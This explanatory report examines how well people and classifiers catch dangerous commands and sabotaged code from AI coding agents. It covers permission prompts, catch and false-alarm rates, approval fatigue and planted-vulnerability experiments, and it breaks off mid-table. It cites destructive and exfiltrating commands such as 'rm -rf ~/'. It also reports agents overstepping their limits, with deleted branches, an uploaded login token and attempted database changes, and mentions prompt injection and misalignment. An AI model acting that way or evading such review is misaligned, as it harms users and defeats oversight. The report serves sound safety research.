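# Whether human reviewers can recognise dangerous shell commands and code

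## What reviewers are asked to judge and how detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands, edit files and take other actions, as well as write text. Programmers use agents to write, test and change software, and a person usually has some control over the result. A reviewer is anyone who approves commands before they run, reads finished code before it is added to a project, or compares two pieces of an agent's work so that a company can train a model on the choice.

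Review protects people only if reviewers notice when a command would destroy data or leak secrets, or when a program silently does the wrong thing. How often they notice is hard to measure because the text does not always show the danger, and because a reviewer can catch every danger by blocking everything, without telling safe from dangerous.

### What the reviewer sees

A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as delete a folder or send a file. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works in a terminal, the text window where people type such commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. To fix a bug, the agent might search the project for the faulty function, edit the file, run the tests, read the failure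 and edit again.

Some of these steps stop at a permission prompt, a dialogue that shows the proposed action and asks a person to approve or deny it. In an example from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The person can answer no, yes, or yes and don't ask again about commands that start the same way. The last option saves a rule for later sessions in the same project, so one keypress can approve commands that nobody has seen yet.

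Coding agents take many steps without asking the user for approval. Claude Code normally doesn't ask before running commands that it recognises as read-only, such as `ls` (list a folder) and `cat` (print a file). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks before it leaves its sandbox (an isolated part of the machine), uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of 21 production agent systems used approval at run time as of April 2026. They also note that a single request to reorganise a module can set off dozens of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, most prompts are replaced by a classifier, a model that decides automatically whether to block an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode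 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A rater is a reviewer whose judgement becomes training or evaluation data, usually as a preference label, which records which of two outputs or actions the rater judged better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected such labels on the behaviour of simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and then picked the better clip, called them equal or said that they could not compare them. The database stored each usable answer with the two clips. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average.

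Raters who compare language model answers typically see two side by side and mark a scale of, for example, five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers then reduce the mark to a binary signal before they fit a reward model, which scores outputs for use in training. A rater who rejects answer A because it would wipe a disk therefore produces the same label as one who rejects it for being a little wordy. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, so when both commands are dangerous, one is still labelled as better. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes one way to keep some information about the rater's reasons. A rater who compares two clips of driving also names the most serious reason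 for the choice, with a crash ranked above a pothole, and the label's weight depends on that reason.

People also give preference labels on code and on agents' work. *Copilot Arena* (2025) gathered more than 11,000 pairwise judgements from developers inside their own editors. When whole agent runs are judged, people may do little of the judging. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), panels of three model judges scored the runs, and two people audited a sample of the resulting pairs. On 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Such agreement suggests that the instructions were clear, but two people can also agree because both missed the same thing.

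The score a rater can get without noticing any danger also differs between comparisons and permission prompts. In a comparison, a rater who notices nothing and has no other reason to prefer either command will still pick the safe one half the time.

### Three kinds of danger, and what the text leaves out

Most of what reviewers ought to stop is destructive, exfiltrating or sabotaging. A destructive command destroys data or systems. For example, in `rm -rf ~/`, `rm` removes files, `-rf` makes it remove everything inside a folder without asking, and `~/` is the user's home folder. An exfiltrating command sends private data out, such as by posting a project's password file to a stranger's server. Sabotaging code seems to do its job but is deliberately wrong, like a backup program that copies every folder except one and then reports success. A reviewer can recognise `rm -rf ~/` from one line,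 but to catch the backup program they have to work out which folders it should copy and check whether it does.

Some commands are hard to classify as dangerous or safe. For example, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` only prints the keys to a cloud account, but the agent then has them, and a later command could send them elsewhere.

A command's effect also depends on more than its text. `rm -rf dist/` usually clears the folder where a project keeps its build output, which the next build recreates. `rm -rf /` targets the root folder, which contains the whole system. *Treating / specially*, part of the manual for GNU's widely used version of `rm`, describes how a person can turn a harmless command into a disastrous one by accident. The stray space in `rm -rf / tmp/junk` makes the command target the root folder as well as `tmp/junk`. GNU's `rm` normally refuses to operate on `/`, so `rm -rf /` is less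 dangerous than its reputation suggests, but this refusal does not protect a home folder.

Sometimes a safe command and a dangerous one can also have identical text, and only the state of the machine differs. GNU gives the example of a temporary folder for building software. For convenience, people often make `/home`, where users' files are stored, appear inside that folder, and then forget to disconnect it. Running the routine `rm -rf` on the build folder then deletes everything under `/home` as well.

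The danger of reading a file can also depend on circumstances. `cat ~/.zshrc` prints a shell settings file, which is harmless unless the developer keeps secrets there, such as access keys. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a browser game that included this command. Players had to approve or deny an imaginary agent's commands under time pressure, and 45.9% approved this one. Some objected afterwards that the game's answer was wrong for their machines, and the game's author conceded the point. The game also included `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project lists under that name in another file, and an agent may have rewritten that file a few minutes earlier.

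Wang and colleagues use this dependence to defend human review. They argue that whether it is safe to delete all the `.tmp` files in a project depends on how the user works, which only the user knows. The game's author draws nearly the opposite lesson, that people answering a prompt have to make security judgements without all the relevant facts. Both seem right, but about different facts. Users know best what they wanted, but often do not know what the agent has changed since or where a command will take effect. Anthropic now gives its classifier some facts of the second kind, such as whether a `git push` (an upload of code) goes to a public or a private destination, because the same push can be routine in one case and exfiltration in the other.

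A planted flaw is a defect or dangerous command that experimenters insert so that they know the right answer. They need to specify its context as well as its text, or the answer key will be wrong for some reviewers.

### Why an agent would do it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. It may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. An attacker may hijack it with instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in the post that it was not then seeing this in practice.

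When an agent is overeager or makes an honest mistake, nothing is concealed. According to Anthropic, overeager actions are hard to recognise because they look like reasonable problem-solving, taken further than the user authorised. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides the instructions and has every reason to make the resulting command look routine too. A misaligned model would also have a motive to disguise what it was doing. Deliberate sabotage by an agent therefore suggests injection or misalignment, although an honest bug could produce exactly the same faulty backup program.

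Evidence about how well reviewers detect danger from one cause may not apply to danger from another. Exercises with hidden flaws imitate an adversary, whereas Anthropic attributes all the past incidents it names in the same post (deleted remote branches, a login token uploaded to an internal cluster, and attempted changes to a production database) to overeagerness. A reviewer could be good at spotting a reckless deletion but bad at finding a disguised fault, or the reverse.

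Even without an adversary, the agent's wording can influence the decision. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and its descriptions of commands from the classifier's input so that this text cannot lead to a bad decision. A person at a permission prompt, however, sees both the description and the command.

### Catch rates, false alarms and caution

Paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in a study that Anthropic ran, while players of the scalex.dev game caught about two thirds. These rates are not a fair comparison of skill, because the players knew they were looking for threats and the testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. People who expect danger block more commands, whether dangerous or safe.

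Two rates are needed to distinguish reviewers' ability to recognise danger from their general caution. The catch rate is the share of dangerous items that reviewers stop, and the miss rate is the share they let through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that they block or flag. For its classifier, Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. Prevalence is the share of all items shown that are dangerous.

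Signal detection theory combines the first two rates. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets out the idea behind it. Applied to commands, it says that each one arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmless commands spread over a bell curve of suspicion, and dangerous ones over a second bell curve further up the scale. The curves overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold, the criterion, and block whatever falls above it. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

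$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(20%) is about −0.84. If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their centres. At 0 the reviewer cannot tell dangerous from harmless, and a higher d′ means the reviewer tells them apart better. The criterion c measures bias towards one answer, and a positive value means a bias towards "no", according to the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. This can be confusing here, because a reviewer presses Yes to say "no, I see no danger".

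Take two invented reviewers. Ann catches 90% of dangerous commands and blocks 50% of harmless ones. Ben catches 66% and blocks 20%.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 20% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| c (negative = quick to block) | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| Commands blocked per 1,000, if one is dangerous | about 500 | about 200 |
| Share of those blocks that are right | 0.18% | 0.33% |

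Ann's d′ is almost the same as Ben's. Her catch rate is far higher almost entirely because she has a lower threshold for flagging. If Ben lowered his threshold until he also caught 90%, his false-alarm rate would rise to about 51%.

The last two rows depend on prevalence. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, Ben stops on average 0.66 dangerous commands and about 200 harmless ones per 1,000 reviewed, so about 0.3% of his alarms are right. In the scalex.dev game, where about 34% of the commands were threats, 63% of his alarms would be right with the same catch and false-alarm rates. For even half of his alarms to be right at one in 1,000, he would need a false-alarm rate below 0.07%, which at his present catch rate means a d′ of about 3.6.

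Whether Ann's caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. At this prevalence, she blocks roughly 1,250 more harmless commands than Ben for each additional dangerous one she stops. That is worthwhile if the danger is losing a company's database and a false alarm takes a few seconds to deal with, but not if the interruptions lead her to switch the prompts off.

### What different evidence can establish

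These rates can be measured directly only when the right answer is known, so experiments are the main evidence. Even then, the rates apply only to the reviewers, tasks and prevalences tested, and some experiments measure only one of the two rates needed to calculate d′. In Anthropic's study, researchers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response, which gave a catch rate across 1,053 testers. Anthropic's account does not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from general caution and how much from recognising the danger.

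In some contests, people try to write a program with a hidden fault that the judges will miss. One successful entry shows that such judges can miss such a fault. It is weak evidence of how often they would miss ordinary faults, because the entrants are trying hard and the organisers publicise the best entries.

Records from real use include realistic commands and realistic reviewer boredom, but they don't show how many dangerous commands reviewers saw. Anthropic assembled a test set of 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed could not enter the set, so it can't be used to calculate what share of dangerous actions people notice. Approval logs have the same gap. Suppose a log shows 970 approvals and 30 refusals, and exactly one of the 1,000 commands was dangerous. Those totals are consistent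 with a catch rate of 100%, if reviewers refused that command, or 0%, if they approved it.

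## Experiments with people approving an agent's commands

Most people approve a dangerous command when they are not expecting one. Whether people expected a dangerous command probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's testers and the players of the scalex.dev game, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Reviewers miss some dangerous commands because the prompt leaves out information they need.

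### One dangerous prompt per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what Anthropic describes as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced one prompt. The command was only text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved and allowed 6 that the tester had refused. The other cells follow by subtraction:

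| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Human review is most useful if people catch the commands that the classifier misses, but the testers did worse on those commands. They refused only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier allowed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The most likely reason for the gap is that some commands had less obvious signs of danger, so both the testers and the classifier were more likely to miss them. However, six is a small number, and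 Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw. If most of the 116 were the same command, a single unusual command could explain the pattern.

The classifier's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version in April on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about the target or scale of an action. The classifier let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because it did not check edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 actions it did check, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no more likely to block a dangerous action than a harmless one.

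### Whether the testers grew tired

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more permission prompts. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier caught a similar share of dangerous commands throughout, which is evidence that the later ones were not simply harder to recognise.

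Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The difference may not be due to fatigue, because testers who reach a fiftieth prompt may be people who click quickly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that careful testers catch the dangerous command 20% of the time and hasty ones 5% of the time, however long they work. If 80% of the testers who see the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If only hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the catch rate after that point is 5%. The decline would look the same as in the real data, even though no tester's attention had changed.

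The testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts. After 50 of them, even a well-rested person could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. Researchers could remove the difference between fast and slow testers by having everyone answer the same number of prompts and choosing at random when the dangerous one appears. To separate tiredness from learning, they would need a further change, such as giving some testers a break halfway through.

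The scalex.dev game offers a partial check. Its author grouped plays by how many commands the player completed, excluding players who blocked everything. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end. Players in each group worked at a similar pace, so the rise is harder to attribute to a mix of fast and slow players. It is also hard to attribute to fatigue, because an average play lasted only about ten decisions and players were running out of time.

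Habituation is narrower than fatigue. It means that a person responds less to the same sight with repetition, even if they are not tired. In 2018, Vance and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings using brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that repeated exposure can reduce attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes similar research on consent dialogs, which people tend to accept out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. An agent's permission prompts all look much alike, so people seem likely to habituate to them.

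Rest should help a tired reviewer, and changing how the approval prompt looks should help one who has stopped noticing it. Neither would be much help to a reviewer who has correctly learned that nearly all prompts are harmless.

Developers also report inattention in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea that knowing the risk is enough to make developers review actions carefully.

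Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They also warned toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they can show that developers skim prompts but not how many dangerous commands they approve.

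### What the 13.6% leaves open

Without the testers' false-alarm rate, a catch rate of 13.6% is compatible with very different levels of skill:

| Share of harmless prompts refused (assumed) | d′ at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

If the testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones about as well as Ben, the invented reviewer from the previous section, but had to be far more suspicious than Ben before they refused. If they refused 10%, they were close to guessing. Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts, which makes it less likely that the testers were close to guessing, though people in a study may behave differently.

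The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, and deleting a folder in a throwaway environment does no harm, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Their level of software experience is also unclear, because they are described as professional testers in the post's text but as paid developers in the caption of Anthropic's chart. An engineer responsible for a production database might well do better than either group.

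Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment as part of its case for replacing most prompts with its own classifier. The post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was. People can disagree about which actions are risky: when reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two people).

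These objections don't make it likely that the true catch rate for unwarned people is high, because a few disputed commands could not account for a miss rate of 86%. They matter more for explaining why testers missed the commands. The testers may have failed to recognise the danger, failed to read the prompt, or not cared.

### A game in which players expected threats

The data from scalex.dev cover more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions. At a prevalence of about 34%, an average play contained three or four threats. How often players missed a threat depended heavily on its kind:

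| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system or its settings | adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or running outside code | sending data to an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

Players let the agent read cloud credentials, or do something similar, three times as often as they let it do something obviously destructive. They may have been matching commands against a short list of notorious ones, which would also explain why they blocked the usually harmless `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. Combining that false-alarm rate with the 88.3% catch rate for obviously destructive commands gives a d′ of about 1.3. Players could tell a catastrophic deletion from a routine one, but much less reliably than one would think from the 11.7% miss rate alone.

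Players also often blocked two other harmless commands. One sets the package manager npm to download from a company's internal server, and players blocked it 59% of the time. The other stops whatever program is using a particular network port, and they blocked it 43% of the time. The game's author picked out these cases because players blocked them so often, which means the figures don't show how often players block harmless commands in general.

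Over a whole play, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five harmless commands. The others with perfect records were more cautious, and some blocked everything. Luck will also account for some perfect records, since a typical play had only three or four threats. By contrast, 7% of players approved every prompt.

Players most often missed threats with familiar names. They missed three npm scripts called `analyze`, `setup` and `deploy` 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other exfiltration-style attacks. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any of the other 36 threats. The game printed the script in the agent's history just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside server. Most players approved it anyway, perhaps because the clock left them no time to read the script.

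The game's overall miss rate is hard to generalise to real work. The players chose to take part, many after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They worked against a clock, and the game froze for a few seconds after each mistake. Anyone who played more than once could have learned the answers. The comparisons between kinds of command are more trustworthy, because similar players saw every kind under the same pressure.

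### Why warned and unwarned people differ so much

The players were warned, lost points for approving a threat, and saw threats constantly, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one threat among otherwise routine prompts.

Signal detection theory predicts that people should respond to rarity by demanding more evidence. If *p* is the prevalence, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should block a command only when

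$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The ratio of safe to dangerous commands, (1 − *p*)/*p*, was about 1.9 in the game. If one command in 50 is dangerous, the ratio is 49, so a reviewer who weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way as in the game should want about 25 times stronger evidence before blocking. Part of the testers' high miss rate could be a sensible response to prompts that are nearly always safe, but only if the reviewer also allows for how much worse a miss can be than a needless refusal.

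Experiments on visual search show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

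The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was mixing in short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also raised the false-alarm rate, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target rather than better at spotting one.

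A higher threshold may not fully explain the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. If that holds for permission prompts, giving reviewers fewer prompts would help more than telling them to be more suspicious.

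Emails are closer to shell commands than pictures are, because the reader has to judge text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had three groups sort malicious emails from legitimate ones, with a malicious share of 20%, 5% or 1%. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review that describes the experiment, concludes that attackers have the advantage where attacks are infrequent. A classifier that removes most dangerous commands before they reach a permission prompt may therefore make the rest easier to miss, because they become rarer among the commands a person reviews.

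Rarity alone is still unlikely to explain a miss rate of 86%. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, and they knew what they were looking for. The testers had not been told what to look for, and another experiment suggests that this makes a large difference.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job applicant or working on a software project. The researchers had compromised the agent, for instance with a hidden note in an applicant's CV, and did not present the task as a security test. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts were often more easily deceived than others, which Li and colleagues attribute to a habit of trusting the agent's process without checking its content. The participants were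 not answering permission prompts, so 8.6% and 13.6% do not measure quite the same thing. But in both experiments, the great majority of people who had no warning did not notice the attack, or at least did not act on it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people let many dangerous or unwanted actions through even though such actions were common. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreach and completed 94.1% of the required actions. Their catch rate was therefore about 60% and their false-alarm rate about 6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

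Some of this overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Without that item, the miss rate falls to about 32%. About 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the same share let the agent read private messages, and 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Participants in Yan's study did not approve less overreach when it made up more of their prompts. This is not what we would expect if rarity makes people less vigilant. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Overreach therefore made up 70% of this group's prompts, against 39% for people who saw every action. The group approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% approved by people who saw every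 action. The gap may be chance, and 10 prompts give people little time to notice how common overreach is. People may also relax when they know that a model has already filtered the actions. Still, it would be unwise to assume that showing people fewer, riskier prompts will by itself make them more careful.

The cleanest test would vary one thing at a time, such as whether reviewers are told to look for security flaws. Researchers have given that instruction to some code reviewers and not others, but no published experiment appears to have done this with permission prompts while keeping the commands and how often they appear the same.

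### What people can tell from the prompt

Careful review does not help if the approval prompt leaves out the relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that it has filled with the raw invoice rows. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

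Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt. The d′ values below follow from the pooled counts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
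| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People shown a short description of each request refused only 45% of the unsafe ones. Half of all requests were unsafe, so rarity cannot explain the misses. People shown the fullest prompt refused 76% of unsafe requests, but part of this gain came from greater caution, since they also refused more harmless ones. If they had refused only 8.3% of harmless requests, as the short-description group did, their d′ of 1.8 (a measure of how well they told safe from unsafe) implies that they would have refused about 65% of unsafe ones. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from telling safe from unsafe more accurately.

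The evidence for arranging the facts better is weaker than the evidence for supplying them. Each version had only 20 people, and the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Extra facts also slow people down. Even the better-arranged prompt took twice as long as the short one, and a developer who faces dozens of prompts a day may not spend half a minute on each.

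The volunteers in this study judged office tasks described in plain language. Shell commands add a difficulty because the reviewer has to work out from terse notation what they will do. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people get this right, which is a basic question for human approval. A simple test would be to show people a command and the folder where it will run, ask which files it will change or send, and then run it on an isolated copy of the folder to check the answers.

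The closest studies evaluate tools that help people understand shell commands, rather than people's decisions to approve an agent's commands. *RACONTEUR* (2024) describes a language-model tool that explains shell commands. In its evaluation, people saw 20 malicious and 20 benign commands with explanations from four models, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the command and judge whether it was malicious. People can find an explanation helpful and still misjudge the command, so the ratings do not measure how often they would approve a malicious one. For *ShellVis* (2026), seven programmers with 1 to 20 years of shell-scripting experience tried a tool that shows a script's effects in a sandbox as they write it. One task was to rename files using the titles inside them, which could go wrong if a title contained spaces. The study examined how programmers use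 this feedback, not how well they predict a script's effects without it.

User complaints suggest that the problem is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. Some of the commands were long, hard-to-interpret one-liners, but short ones could be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Commenting on Anthropic's August post, the programmer Simon Willison worried that a malicious package could look like an ordinary step in preparing a project's tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against that.

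Information about a command's effects can help an automatic approver tell harmful commands from safe ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired dangerous tasks with safe twins, in which the corresponding command did no harm. Without this information, the paper's own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The approver was a model, so these rates cannot be used as estimates for people. Whether the same report would help a person as much is untested. It would help only if the person read it, and most players of the scalex.dev game apparently did not read the script printed above `npm run analyze`.

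## Code-review experiments with planted vulnerabilities

In code review, a developer reads and comments on someone else's change to a program before it becomes part of the project. In an experiment where everyone saw the same code, reviewers told to look for security flaws were roughly three times as likely as the others to find at least one, but more than a quarter of them still found none.

### How the experiments work

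In these experiments, researchers write a realistic code change that contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Developers review the change and leave comments, and the researchers count how many of them report the flaw. The researchers invite developers to a study of code review in general, because people who knew the real subject would look harder for security problems than they do at work. Afterwards the researchers reveal the flaw and ask the developers why they found or missed it.

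Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich led two such experiments. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested 146 people, and *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested 150. In both, about seven in ten participants had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed one Java change of roughly 140 to 160 lines on a page that imitated the review tool Gerrit.

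Every change contained a vulnerability, so there were no clean changes from which to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. However, caution inflates the catch rate less in code review than at a permission prompt, because reviewers get credit only for pointing to the actual flaw. Reviewers who comment on everything faintly suspicious will find more real flaws, but they still have to read the code.

The planted flaws imitate honest mistakes. The researchers based them on public lists of common weaknesses, and reviewers could see the code they needed to find them. A saboteur would instead pick a flaw that reviewers rarely notice, so the catch rates are more likely to overstate than to understate how often reviewers would stop a skilled saboteur. Contests with deliberately hidden flaws test this more directly. The catch rates should apply better to overeager or mistaken agents.

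The participants also probably cared more about reviewing than the average developer does, since 165 of the 522 people who opened the link in 2022 finished. But they had no stake in the code, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be more attentive when they review their own projects.

### A familiar attack and an unfamiliar one

The change in the 2021 experiment added a feature for managing employees' holidays, and each reviewer received one of two versions at random. In the first, the program pasted text from the user straight into a database query, so a malicious user could change what the query did. This is called SQL injection and is a standard textbook example of an attack. In the second, employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the program didn't check that the number of days was positive, so someone who entered a negative number would be paid instead of charged.

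Both flaws have the same cause, which is that the program trusts input it has not checked. A simple check would fix either of them. Reviewers found the first far more often, as the counts in the paper's tables show:

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Missed it at first, found it after a warning | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
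| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers who caught the injection most often explained that it was common and easy to notice. Those who caught the quantity flaw more often credited a habit, such as always checking how a function handles user input. The injection can be recognised by its appearance, but the quantity flaw looks like ordinary arithmetic until the reader considers negative quantities. Players of the scalex.dev game similarly blocked notorious deletions but let through npm scripts with ordinary names.

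Carelessness does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers had also planted an ordinary, non-security bug, which about half of the reviewers found. Of the 66 reviewers whose code contained the quantity flaw, 37 found the ordinary bug and only 14 found the vulnerability. Those who found the bug were not detectably more likely to find the vulnerability, so a reviewer can read code closely enough to correct its logic without considering how someone might abuse it.

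After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Anyone who had not found it could look again. Another 20 people found it on the second look, but 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw they had been given, 45 of them in the quantity group.

The experiment can't show exactly how much of the gain came from the warning, because no group reread the code without one. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that rereading alone achieved little, although by then people were searching for something else. Some participants had noticed the injection the first time but were unsure whether it counted as a problem. The warning made them more willing to report what they had already seen.

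A warning can also lead reviewers to mistake an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Eight of the explanations for missing the quantity flaw described this mistake. Telling a reviewer that something is wrong with an agent's code may have the same effect if the code has an obvious defect as well as a dangerous one.

### Asking for a security review

The 2022 experiment gives better evidence about instructions because the researchers assigned them at random and measured a first review. The code change let people register for a web service and had two flaws. After a database error, the program copied users' sensitive details into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

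One group received no special instructions. The other three read a definition of a vulnerability and were told that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two of those three also had a checklist.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the leak to the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction only | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
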